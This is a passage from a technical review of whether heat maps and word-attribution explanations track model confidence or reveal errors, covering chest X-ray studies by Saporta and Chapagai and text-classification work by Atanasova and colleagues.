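The network gives each finding its own probability of being present, and the study uses that probability as its measure of confidence. This differs from confidence in the network's answer, which can also be that the finding is absent. A 2% probability of pleural effusion, for example, means a nearly certain answer that there is no effusion, but the study would count it as very low confidence.

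Saporta and colleagues used linear regression to predict the overlap from the probability, first for each finding and then for all ten together. They also computed Spearman's rank correlation. The pooled analysis had 2,365 cases, each pairing one X-ray with one finding. The slope was 0.109 (95% confidence interval 0.083 to 0.135) and the rank correlation was 0.285 (0.248 to 0.322).

This relation is weak. With a slope of 0.109, the expected overlap rises by about 0.05 when the probability rises from 50% to 93%. The squared rank correlation is 0.08, so the ranking by confidence accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranking by overlap.

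The relation was positive for all ten findings taken separately, so it can't come only from pooling different findings. The p-values were below 0.001 for every finding except pneumothorax and lung lesions, which had the fewest cases.

The highest rank correlation, 0.734 for pneumothorax, comes from only 11 cases. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.9 by a standard approximation, so the true correlation may be no stronger than the pooled one. The next highest, 0.690 for pleural effusion, is a much more precise estimate. The steepest slope was 1.974, for enlarged cardiomediastinum. Because overlap can't exceed 1, a slope that steep is possible only if the network's probabilities for this finding mostly lie within a narrow range.

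### Wrong predictions count as zero

The overlap analysis included false positives and false negatives, because Saporta and colleagues wanted to examine those too. Wrong predictions had to get some overlap score, and the methods section shows how they got it. For each finding, the researchers chose a probability cut-off between 0 and 0.8, whichever gave the best average overlap on a separate validation set. If the network's probability was below the cut-off, they replaced the heat map with an empty one. The scores then follow from the definition of overlap:

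| Case | Finding present? | Probability | Area taken from the map | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Yes | Above cut-off | As drawn | 0 to 1 |
| False positive | No | Above cut-off | As drawn | 0 |
| False negative | Yes | Below cut-off | Empty | 0 |
| True negative | No | Below cut-off | Empty | Undefined |

The test set has 6,680 combinations of X-ray and finding, so the 2,365 cases in the analysis are evidently those left after removing the true negatives. Each wrong prediction among them counts as zero, regardless of how good its map was.

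The false negatives are the more serious problem. The researchers set overlap to zero whenever the probability was below the cut-off, so every false negative has zero overlap. Grad-CAM may have highlighted the diseased area perfectly in some of these cases, but the analysis would still record a low probability and no overlap. This rule could also explain the slope of 1.974. Overlap jumps from zero to its usual level at the cut-off, so the fitted line will be steep if most probabilities are close to the cut-off.

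False positives add to the correlation because they count as zero overlap and are less common among confident predictions. If the network is calibrated and the maps of its true positives have an average overlap of $q$ at every level of confidence, the average overlap at a probability $p$ above the cut-off is $pq$. This average rises with confidence even though the maps of correct predictions don't get any better.

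The whole pooled slope of 0.109 could come from confident predictions being right more often. An average overlap of 0.11 among true positives would be enough to produce it, and even support devices, which had some of the worst maps in the study, averaged 0.163. The calculation doesn't prove this, because the network may not be calibrated and pooling ten findings can flatten a slope as well as steepen it.

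Counting false positives as zero is reasonable in a test of the whole system, because a radiologist gains nothing from a heat map that leads her to a healthy part of the lung. But a calibrated probability already gives her the chance that the prediction is wrong, and she would expect the map to be wrong in that case. She can't tell from the probability whether the map of a correct prediction is in the right place.

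The hit-rate analysis is closer to answering this. The researchers restricted it to true positives because every heat map has a brightest pixel, so a false positive would always count as a miss. Among these true positives, confidence was positively correlated with hits for only four of the ten findings. In a July 2022 preprint, Saporta and colleagues had still described the hit-rate results as "comparable" to those for overlap.

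The weaker result doesn't prove that the relation disappears among correct predictions. A hit or miss contains less information than an overlap score. Leaving out wrong predictions also makes the samples smaller and, by removing the lowest probabilities, tends to weaken any correlation. The most informative analysis would have compared overlap with confidence among true positives only, but the study doesn't report it.

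### Large findings and small ones

Even among true positives, a correlation could arise because some findings are easier to detect and highlight. Saporta and colleagues measured the size and shape of every outlined finding and related each measurement to the overlap, this time using only true positives. They rescaled the measurements from 0 to 1, so each coefficient gives the expected change in overlap as that measurement goes from its lowest value to its highest.

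| Property of the finding | Change in overlap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.566 | 0.526 to 0.606 |
| Elongation (length divided by width) | −0.425 | −0.497 to −0.354 |
| Irrectangularity (how poorly it fills a rectangle) | −0.256 | −0.292 to −0.219 |
| Number of separate areas | −0.115 | −0.220 to −0.010 |

The last coefficient was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. The coefficient for size is about five times the pooled slope for confidence, and both variables range from 0 to 1. The comparison is rough because the confidence analysis also included wrong predictions, but size clearly matters a lot.

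Saporta and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's low resolution is the cause. Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over an image of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell covers about 0.5% of the image. If a small nodule fills a quarter of one cell and the map marks that whole cell, the overlap is only 0.25, even though it is the right cell. Long, thin objects such as tubes have low overlap for the same reason. An enlarged heart covers many cells, so errors at its edge reduce the overlap much less.

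Size would explain the correlation with confidence if the network also gave higher probabilities to larger findings. That seems likely, since a large effusion is hard to miss, but the study doesn't report whether this is so. Analyzing each type of finding separately doesn't solve the problem, because effusions, for example, vary in size too. Saporta and colleagues used only one predictor in each regression, so none of their results show the effect of confidence among findings of equal size.

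This matters less if the goal is only to predict which maps will be good. A high probability could be a useful sign of a good map even if lesion size is the reason for both. But the sign would be less reliable in a hospital whose patients have smaller lesions.

Other researchers can check much of this because Stanford AIMI's *CheXlocalize* provides both sets of radiologists' outlines, for 234 validation X-rays and the 668 test X-rays. They could produce heat maps with a trained network, then regress overlap on confidence among true positives, controlling for size and shape, to see how much of the relation remains.

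The ensemble is another possible cause of the correlation. Averaging improved the overlap for all ten findings compared with the best single version of the network. When the versions agree on an X-ray, their average probability can be very high and their averaged map may be sharper, while disagreement may lower the probability and blur the map. The correlation could therefore partly reflect agreement within the ensemble, and it might be weaker for a hospital that runs a single network.

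### Are the maps safer to use when the network is confident?

Saporta and colleagues tentatively suggest that heat maps may be safer as an aid to clinicians when the network is highly confident that a finding is present. Their data support the weaker claim that, in the test set, when the network assigned a finding a higher probability, its heat map was somewhat more likely to overlap with real disease. This was at least partly because the disease was more likely to be present.

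The results for support devices are a good reason not to assume that a network that detects something well also locates it well. The network distinguished X-rays with and without devices almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969. Yet even when it correctly detected a device, the brightest pixel of the heat map was on the device only 35.5% of the time.

The study also cannot determine whether the network or Grad-CAM is at fault when a map is wrong. Saporta and colleagues describe a "nightmare scenario" in which people reject a sound network because of a bad map. Likewise, if maps really are better for confident predictions, the network may be using better evidence, or Grad-CAM may just be showing the evidence more accurately.

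Safety also depends on how clinicians use the maps, and no clinicians used them in this study. The dangerous case is a confident false positive with a convincing map. Researchers have to compare maps of correct and incorrect predictions at the same confidence to find out whether a radiologist could recognize such an error from the map, as a 2026 test at three hospitals did.

### Accurate models and good explanations

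Separate evidence about whole models seems to support the same conclusion. Jia, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, trained seven image networks on two tasks: naming the species of bird in a photograph, from 200 possibilities, and telling whether a photograph contained kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. They explained the predictions with four attribution methods and compared the results with boxes around the birds or with the tree pixels that experts had selected.

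Their quality score was a pixel-level AUROC, the probability that a random pixel inside the expert's region has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. Unlike overlap, the score doesn't require a brightness cut-off. In one of their examples the score was 0.64, while the share of highlighted pixels inside the expert's region ranged from 29% to 66% depending on the cut-off.

Across the seven networks, accuracy was positively correlated with average explanation quality for all four methods. The correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 for birds and from 0.67 to 0.79 for trees. With only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and only one of the eight did. There were also exceptions on the bird task. With the Guided GradCAM method, SqueezeNet scored 0.678 despite an accuracy of only 61.4%, while VGG-11 had an accuracy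 of 71.7% but scored 0.526, close to chance.

Jia and colleagues also followed each network through 50 rounds of training and found positive correlations in every case, from 0.21 to 0.97. This evidence is weaker than it looks because accuracy and explanation quality both tend to improve as a network learns, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

They conclude that models tend to make correct predictions when the explanations are good. But they compared averages over all the test images, and never compared the right and wrong predictions of one network. These two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose one network is right 60% of the time, and its explanations score 0.50 when it is right and 0.60 when it is wrong. Another is right 90% of the time, with scores of 0.65 and 0.75. The averages are 0.54 and 0.66, so the more accurate network has better explanations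 on average. But within each network, the wrong predictions have the better explanations, so a user would be mistaken to trust a prediction because its explanation was good.

Extending a finding about accuracy to confidence requires a further inference. Jia and colleagues' closest measure of confidence was the test loss, which is low when a network gives high probabilities to the correct classes. Test loss was negatively correlated with explanation quality across the seven networks, but like accuracy, it is an average for each network and requires the true labels.

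Their results are more useful for choosing between models. On the tree task, they held back a tenth of the photographs and used them to select the version of each network with the best weighted average of accuracy and explanation quality. With a suitable weight, this improved accuracy on new photographs for six of the seven networks compared with selecting on accuracy alone, but always by less than one percentage point.

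## Three hospitals: whether heat maps reveal errors that confidence misses

A hospital that has chosen its network still has to work out which individual predictions are wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heat maps help with this when the network's confidence is already available, and found that they mostly don't. Adding a heat map score to a confidence-based error detector improved its AUROC by at most 0.011, and at one site it made the detector worse.

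### The networks and their mistakes

Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. The networks were DenseNet-121, the convolutional design that Saporta and colleagues used for their confidence analysis, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and relates them to one another. They tested both on 21,834 held-out X-rays from NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as a single site. Each pairing of an X-ray with a finding counts as one decision. Each network made 303,768 decisions, covering twelve findings at NIH and Hanoi and eight at Stanford.

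A network flags a finding when it gives the finding a probability above a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each finding using NIH data. Their main measure of confidence is the absolute margin, which is the distance in log-odds between the probability and the threshold, in either direction. If the threshold is 20%, a probability of 40% produces a flag with a margin of 0.98, while a probability of 8% produces no flag and has a margin of 1.06. The network therefore counts as slightly more confident that the finding is absent at 8% than that it is present at 40%.

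Between 47% and 66% of flags were false positives, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to detect. The networks also made different mistakes at different hospitals. At Stanford, DenseNet was still fairly good at ranking X-rays with edema above those without (AUROC 0.83), but at the NIH threshold it flagged only 0.8% of the edema cases, compared with 42.4% at NIH. A warning about individual errors would be most valuable after a network moves to a new hospital.

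### Scoring a map without knowing the diagnosis

Instead of overlap with the disease, Chapagai and colleagues used anatomical enrichment, which requires only an outline of the chest, and a separate program can draw that:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the attribution that lies inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}.$$

Suppose the chest covers half of the image and 80% of the attribution lies inside it. The enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the whole image would get 1, and a map entirely inside the chest would get 2. Dividing by the chest's share of the image corrects for framing. If another hospital crops its X-rays so tightly that the chest covers 80% of the image, an even map has 80% of its attribution inside the chest, but its enrichment is still 1.

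Enrichment is an easy test for a heat map to pass. The chest region contained, on average, at least 96% of each area that radiologists had marked as diseased, but it also contained the rest of the chest, so a map that highlights the wrong lung scores as well as one that highlights the tumour. The score can only detect maps that highlight areas outside the chest, such as the shoulder or a marker in the corner of the film. DenseNet produced few such maps, as fewer than 3% of its flags had a Grad-CAM enrichment below 1.

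The researchers measured how well a score detects errors by computing its AUROC for failure detection, which compares correct decisions with wrong ones in pairs. Here is a made-up example with five flags.

| Flag | Correct? | Margin | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.0 | 1.70 |
| 2 | Yes | 1.2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.4 | 1.60 |
| 4 | No | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| 5 | No | 0.3 | 1.55 |

Pairing each of the three correct flags with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The correct flag has the larger margin in five of them, so the margin's AUROC is 0.83. It has the higher enrichment in only three, so enrichment's AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

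### Wrong flags had ordinary heat maps

The real results for flagged findings were fairly close to this example, although the margin did less well. The last column shows the results when the researchers added enrichment to a detector that already used confidence.

| Network | Site | AUROC of margin | AUROC of enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
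| DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121 | Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16 | NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| ViT-B/16 | Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT-B/16 | Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The detector was a logistic regression with two inputs, the margin and the agreement between the network's outputs for an X-ray and for its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted it with and without enrichment on half of the NIH test patients, then compared the two versions on the other half and at the other sites. The largest gain from enrichment was 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out any gain above 0.011, so the study was large enough to have found a useful effect.

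In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, choosing by enrichment slightly raised the share of false flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Confidence is not a strong detector of errors either, but it is hard to beat. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets and found that none of the advanced scores consistently outperformed the plain softmax probability.

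When Chapagai and colleagues replaced the weights of each network's last layer with random numbers, the Grad-CAM maps changed almost completely, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned. Grad-CAM worked poorly on the transformer, where its maps were nearly uniform, but LIME and SHAP were no better at finding errors there, with AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544.

Some evidence also suggests that maps of this kind are faithful. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested medical vision-language models, with chest X-ray classifiers as controls. One of its three tests covered each of 256 patches of the X-ray in turn to see whether the highlighted patches were the ones that affected the output. The classifiers passed all three tests, and every vision-language model failed at least one.

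A faithful heat map can still be useless for finding errors. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence is in the chest, as it is for a true positive. If a network mistakes an old scar for a tumour, a faithful map will highlight the scar, which is a plausible place for a tumour.

### How the map and the score are related

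For many convolutional networks, including DenseNet, the heat map and the class score are made of exactly the same numbers. The network's last convolutional layer produces a set of grids $A_k$, each with $H\times W$ cells, and each responding to a different pattern. To get the score for class $c$, the network averages every grid over its cells, multiplies the averages by weights $w_{kc}$, and adds a constant $b_c$, called the bias:

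$$z_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v).$$

A class activation map uses the same weights but skips the averaging, so that every cell keeps its own value:

$$M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v).$$

Adding up the map over all cells and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v)=\sum_k w_{kc}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)=HW\,(z_c-b_c).$$

The map's average value therefore equals the class score minus its bias. This is a form of the completeness property described earlier for Integrated Gradients. Chapagai and colleagues credit the identity to Zhou and colleagues, who introduced class activation maps.

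Grad-CAM gives almost the same map on such a network. Raising any cell of $A_k$ by a small amount changes the score by $w_{kc}/HW$ times that amount, so Grad-CAM's weights are the same $w_{kc}$ divided by a constant. The only other difference is that Grad-CAM discards negative values.

A map might have four cells, with values of 6 and 2 in the two that cover the chest and 1 in each of the others. The average is 2.5, so with a bias of −2 the score is 0.5, which is a probability of 62%. The chest has 8/10 of the total value in 1/2 of the cells, so enrichment is (8/10)/(1/2) = 1.6. Swapping the two pairs of values puts most of the evidence outside the chest. Enrichment then falls to 0.4, but the score and the probability stay the same.

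So the total evidence in the map repeats the score, and adding it to an error detector that already has the score would not help. But the identity allows the same score wherever the evidence lies in the image. For flagged findings, location varied almost independently of confidence, with a rank correlation between enrichment and the margin of at most 0.15 in absolute value for both networks. Enrichment therefore did not duplicate the margin, but it still failed to reveal errors because it had little to do with whether the flag was right.

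Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe the opposite failure in image classifiers generally. Many error detectors based on a network's internal features add nothing when combined with the softmax probability, because they measure how well the classes separate, which the probability already reflects. A measure of how unusual an image is for its predicted class did add information. It is computed from the part of the image's features that the main directions of variation leave out. A network's internals can thus contain information about errors that its confidence lacks, even if a score for where the evidence is located doesn't capture it.

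The map and the decision are also linked more loosely, because both come from the same features and weights. An error in the features affects both, so the map can't provide the independent check that a second radiologist could. For example, if DenseNet responds to two crossing ribs as it would to a nodule, the nodule score rises and the map highlights the crossing.

### Missed findings and near misses

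Among the findings DenseNet didn't flag, enrichment tended to be higher when the network was wrong, meaning the finding was present, than when it was right. As a predictor of correctness, enrichment had an AUROC of 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. The Hanoi figure means that a missed finding had more concentrated evidence than a correct negative in about 78% of pairs.

Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses. Suppose a faint patch of pneumonia raises the network's score to just below the threshold. The network classifies the image as negative, but enrichment is high because the evidence is concentrated on the patch. In a healthy chest, the network detects little evidence of pneumonia anywhere, and any positive values in the map are less likely to be concentrated on the chest.

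The margin already reveals most near misses, because a score just below the threshold has a small margin. Accordingly, enrichment correlated with the margin at −0.36 to −0.50 for DenseNet's unflagged findings. The margin alone detected DenseNet's missed findings with an AUROC of 0.697 to 0.842. Adding enrichment, with weights fitted at NIH, raised the AUROC by less than 0.002 for DenseNet and less than 0.008 for the transformer.

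Enrichment did help when the researchers refitted the detector with labels from each site. It improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet in Hanoi. This is the study's best evidence that heat maps can add something to confidence. But a hospital would need its own labelled X-rays to get the benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues argue that it would do better to use those X-rays to adjust its thresholds. Their results from Stanford, where the NIH threshold missed over 99% of edema, strongly support that argument.

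The near misses also help reconcile this study with that of Saporta and colleagues, who found that maps were better when the network gave a finding a higher probability. An unflagged finding with a smaller margin has a higher score relative to its threshold, so a correlation of −0.36 to −0.50 with the margin is a correlation of +0.36 to +0.50 with the score, in the same direction as the earlier result. For flagged findings, the correlation is close to zero. Saporta and colleagues pooled cases from both sides of the threshold, and a study that does this can find a positive correlation even if maps stop improving once the score passes the threshold.

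The earlier study also measured how much the heat maps overlapped with the disease, and it counted the overlap as zero for every wrong prediction. Enrichment counts any location in the chest, so a false positive can score as high as a true positive.

When Chapagai and colleagues compared the maps with marked disease, they also found that DenseNet's maps were better for findings it flagged. At Stanford, the brightest pixel was on the disease for 68.7% of the radiologist-marked findings that DenseNet flagged, compared with 54.1% of all marked findings. The transformer's maps were worse for findings it flagged, at 15.1% compared with 36.8%. Neither comparison includes false positives.

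### The reversal in Hanoi

In the detector fitted at NIH, the weight on enrichment for DenseNet's flags was −0.071. Among flags with the same margin and mirror agreement, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. In Hanoi they were more often right, and when the researchers refitted the detector there, the weight was +0.348. The NIH detector therefore lowered the scores of Hanoi flags with concentrated maps when it should have raised them, and adding enrichment reduced its AUROC there from 0.669 to 0.646.

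The margin alone had reached 0.685 in Hanoi. Agreement between the X-ray and its mirror image was no better than chance there, so including it had already made the detector worse. Any extra signal can do this when its weight comes from another hospital, whether or not the signal comes from an explanation.

LIME and SHAP also changed direction between NIH and Hanoi, so the reversal is not specific to Grad-CAM. Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. DenseNet's flags for an enlarged heart had a median enrichment of about 1.94 at both sites, while its flags for infiltration (a hazy shadow on the lung) had 1.44 at NIH and 1.33 in Hanoi. Enrichment therefore partly reflects which finding the network flagged, and flags for some findings are wrong more often than flags for others.

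Suppose two hospitals each have 100 heart flags, all with an enrichment of 1.9, and 100 infiltration flags, all with an enrichment of 1.4. At the first hospital, 30 of the heart flags and 40 of the infiltration flags are right, so enrichment has an AUROC of 0.45. At the second, 70 of the heart flags and 30 of the infiltration flags are right, and the AUROC is 0.70. Enrichment seems mildly misleading at the first hospital and useful at the second, even though it can't distinguish right flags from wrong ones within either type of finding.

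Something like this seems to have happened in Hanoi. DenseNet flagged infiltration on 195 X-rays there, but only 58 of the 3,000 X-rays had it. At least 70% of the infiltration flags were wrong, compared with 57% of all flags, and the infiltration flags tended to have low enrichment. When each finding was analyzed separately, the median AUROC of enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

Refitting enrichment's weight on local labels didn't make it clearly useful for flagged findings. In Hanoi, enrichment with the refitted weight improved the detector by 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024.

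The maps also changed between hospitals. At Stanford, DenseNet's maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings with enough flags to compare. For enlarged hearts, the median enrichment fell from 1.94 to 1.71. A hospital could use such a change as a sign that its X-rays differ from the training data. But the transformer's maps became more concentrated overall at Stanford, and about half of its flags were still wrong, so the direction of the change is a poor guide to reliability.

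### Whether a better score would find more errors

The NIH labels are the weakest part of the data. A program extracted them from written reports. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, describes a radiologist's review of about 700 images from this collection and another. Labels marking a finding as present were correct less often than the collections' documentation stated, mostly by 10 to 30 percentage points. Labels can also omit findings that are present, so some of the "false positives" at NIH are probably real disease.

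Such noise would only partly hide a good detector. Suppose enrichment had a true AUROC of 0.60, and a fifth of the flags labelled wrong were actually correct and had maps like those of other correct flags. The measured AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58, well above the 0.484 measured for DenseNet at NIH. Panels of radiologists labelled the images at Stanford and Hanoi, and enrichment didn't improve the detection of wrong flags there either.

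A more serious objection is that enrichment ignores where in the chest the evidence lies. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists' boxes around abnormalities with 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three networks, tested on a different set of images from the same Vietnamese collection. Even for correct predictions, at most 15.3% of the attribution fell inside the boxes on average. When a network predicted the wrong finding, its map was still more concentrated on real abnormalities than chance would predict. Even a perfect measure of location would miss these errors, because the networks highlighted a real abnormality but mislabeled it.

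Zain and colleagues also found that, for one of the three networks, 51.4% of missed findings were "attentive", meaning that the heat map highlighted the abnormality although the network didn't report it. They conclude that overlap between a heat map and radiologists' boxes is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

Location may also be a poor guide because much of it is predictable. Qiu turned class activation maps into boxes and moved each box elsewhere on the X-ray without changing its size, for instance to the centre of the image. In the NIH collection, the original boxes outperformed the best of these controls for only two to four of the seven findings, and for an enlarged heart a box in a fixed position was enough. In Stanford's CheXlocalize data, the original boxes outperformed the controls for two of eight findings, while three radiologists outperformed them for four to seven. *Assessing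 the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) had already found that the average of all the boxes in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient, located pneumonia better than seven of eight attribution methods. If a map is in the right place mainly because that kind of disease is usually there, it will be in the same place when the patient is healthy.

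Chapagai and colleagues tested only one summary of each map, and others might do better. They suggest measuring disagreement between explanation methods, which was large in their data. For DenseNet, the correlation between the enrichment of LIME maps and that of Grad-CAM or SHAP maps ranged from 0.063 to 0.454. Nobody in the study looked at the maps as a clinician would. A radiologist might recognise that a bright spot sits on an old rib fracture, which no measure of concentration could detect, or she might find the map convincing and stop looking.

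## Text and logic: whether an explanation shows how confident the model was

The cells of a class activation map average to the network's class score minus a constant, so anyone who knows the constant can work out the score from the map. Many other explanations don't allow this. A list of the three most important words in a film review, for example, can be accurate without showing whether the model was 55% or 99% sure. If an application shows people the explanation but not the probability, they may wrongly assume that a clear explanation comes from a confident model.

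### Recovering confidence from word scores

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) measured how well a simple program could estimate a model's confidence from its explanations. They call this property confidence indication and treat it as one of five signs of a good explanation. They measured confidence as the probability of the predicted class. They reasoned that a confident model has recognised a strong pattern, so the words in that pattern should get high scores for the predicted class and low scores for other classes. If the model is unsure, no word should have a high score for any class.

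They used three datasets in which people had highlighted the important words. In e-SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the other two, it judges the sentiment of film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, and of tweets, which averaged about 20. On each dataset they trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text word by word) and BERT, a transformer. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

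The researchers compared six explanation methods. Three use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and guided backpropagation. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and a gradient method scores each number. To get a single score per word, the researchers tried both averaging these scores and taking the square root of the sum of their squares (their length as a vector). The other three methods run the model on altered versions of the text: LIME, Shapley value sampling (which estimates SHAP values from a sample of word orders) and occlusion (which blanks one word at a time).

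The test starts by explaining the text once for each class. With two classes, it takes each word's score for the predicted class, subtracts its score for the other class, and adds up the differences:

$$\text{total}=\sum_j\big(\phi_{j,\text{predicted}}-\phi_{j,\text{other}}\big),$$

where $\phi_{j,c}$ is the attribution of word $j$ for class $c$. A logistic regression then learns to predict the confidence from this total. With more than two classes, it uses the largest, smallest and average differences instead. The researchers trained the regression on part of the data, applied it to the rest, and recorded the average absolute error, repeating this for five splits of the data.

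Suppose a model judges whether reviews are favourable, and one review contains the words "superb" and "dull". The explanation gives "superb" a score of 1.5 and "dull" a score of −0.5 for the favourable class, and reverses the signs for the unfavourable class. Subtracting each word's unfavourable score from its favourable score gives 3 and −1, which add up to 2. If these differences are contributions to the log-odds and the model starts from 50%, its confidence is 88%. In another review, "superb" and "moving" have differences of 3 and 1, so the total is 4 and the confidence is 98%. The regression can learn this relation between the total and the confidence, and apply it to new reviews.

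BERT was nearly always very confident, so the regression could have a small error by always predicting the average confidence. To prevent this, Atanasova and colleagues also ran a balanced version, repeating the rarer, less confident examples in the regression's training data until every ten-point band of confidence had equal weight. For BERT on tweets, balancing raised the best method's error from 0.073 to 0.169.

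The table shows results for the convolutional network on tweets. The first column of numbers gives the error in the balanced version. The second gives the area under the network's performance curve in a deletion test that masks words in steps of 10%. The last gives the agreement with the words people had highlighted.

| Method | Error in recovered confidence (lower is better) | Area in deletion test (lower is better) | Agreement with people (higher is better) |
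|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.148 | 64.7 | 0.789 |
| LIME | 0.202 | 65.8 | 0.737 |
| Occlusion | 0.250 | 61.2 | 0.760 |
| Gradient × input, average | 0.135 | 64.5 | 0.736 |
| Gradient × input, length | 0.248 | 35.9 | 0.774 |
| Plain gradient, length | 0.248 | 35.7 | 0.815 |

The researchers tested two versions of gradient times input, both starting from the same gradients. Averaging the scores made it the best method for recovering confidence, while taking their vector length made it one of the worst. In the deletion test, however, the length did far better than the average.

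### Totals and rankings

The deletion test and the comparison with people depend only on how a method ranks the words within a text, while the confidence test depends on the size of the scores, regardless of which words they belong to. A method can therefore do well on the confidence test and badly on the other two, or the reverse.

A vector's length is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a class. In the example above, "superb" would get 1.5 for both classes and "dull" 0.5 for both. The differences between classes would all be zero for both reviews, so the regression couldn't tell the two reviews apart. Averaging doesn't help the plain gradient method, which returns absolute values, as *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out.

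In a real network, the scores for two classes needn't be mirror images, but the film review results are similar to the example. With the convolutional network, the gradient methods that lose the signs had errors of 0.129 or 0.130 before balancing, about the same as random word scores (0.130). Averaged gradient times input, which keeps the signs, had an error of 0.071.

That method probably works well on the convolutional network because the network is piecewise linear. Within each linear piece, multiplying every input by its gradient and adding up the products gives the class score minus a constant. BERT and the LSTM aren't piecewise linear, and keeping the signs made little difference for them. On tweets, averaged gradient times input had balanced errors of 0.237 for BERT and 0.268 for the LSTM, compared with 0.252 and 0.273 for the version that uses the length.

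Shapley value sampling did well on all three networks. Adding the words one by one, in any order, changes the output by amounts that add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for a blank one. The method is therefore complete even with few sampled orders. If it explains class scores and there are two classes, the total equals the log-odds minus the log-odds for a blank text, so the regression should recover the confidence almost exactly. However, the measured errors were well above zero, perhaps because the output for a blank text varies with its length.

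Atanasova and colleagues conclude that Shapley value sampling, LIME and occlusion reveal confidence best, which they find unsurprising because all three are based on changes in the model's output. But the evidence for occlusion is weak. On tweets, its balanced error was never more than 0.014 below that of gradient times input with the length, and for the convolutional network it was slightly higher. Occlusion can also give low scores to words that carry the same evidence, such as "love" and "great" in one tweet, even when the model is very confident.

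The averages also hide some large individual errors. For the convolutional network on tweets, the worst balanced error was about 0.48 for both Shapley value sampling and averaged gradient times input. On that network, Shapley value sampling also took about 1,000 times as many operations as a gradient method, even though the network already provides the number being recovered.

Confidence indication is better understood as a measure of information about the output than of explanation quality. An attribution that gave the whole total of 2 to the word "the" would reveal the confidence perfectly without explaining anything, and even a perfect ranking of the words by importance would not reveal the confidence. Atanasova and colleagues averaged confidence indication with the other four properties to get an overall score, so a faithful method could lose points for not revealing confidence. Gradient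 methods still came first or second on every combination of network and dataset.

The test doesn't check whether the confidence is justified either. If a model is 99% sure of a wrong answer, its explanation still gets full marks as long as the regression recovers the 99% from it.

A person may also infer a different level of confidence from an explanation than the regression predicts. Suppose a review contains one word with a difference of 5 and another with a difference of −5. The total is zero and the model is at 50%, but both words would be brightly highlighted, and a reader could easily take that for confidence. This case also contradicts the assumption that an unsure model gives no word a high score. Displays can make the problem worse by rescaling each text's word scores to run from 0 to 1, as an example in the paper does.

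### Training explanations to match confidence

The same group later used confidence indication to train a model. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, built a model on BERT that selects sentences from a text as its explanation and also predicts the answer. During training, a small extra layer tries to predict the model's confidence $p$ from the maximum, minimum, average and standard deviation of its sentence scores. The difference between that prediction $\hat p$ and the actual confidence is added to the training loss:

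$$\mathcal L_{\text{CI}}=|p-\hat p|.$$

The researchers tested this on film reviews, on FEVER, where the model checks a claim against a document, and on MultiRC, where it judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. They measured the gap between the model's confidence and the score of its top sentence.

| Dataset | Gap before | Gap after | Agreement with people before (F1) | Agreement with people after (F1) |
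|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.12 | 0.05 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| FEVER | 0.10 | 0.05 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC | 0.05 | 0.04 | 78.3 | 78.1 |

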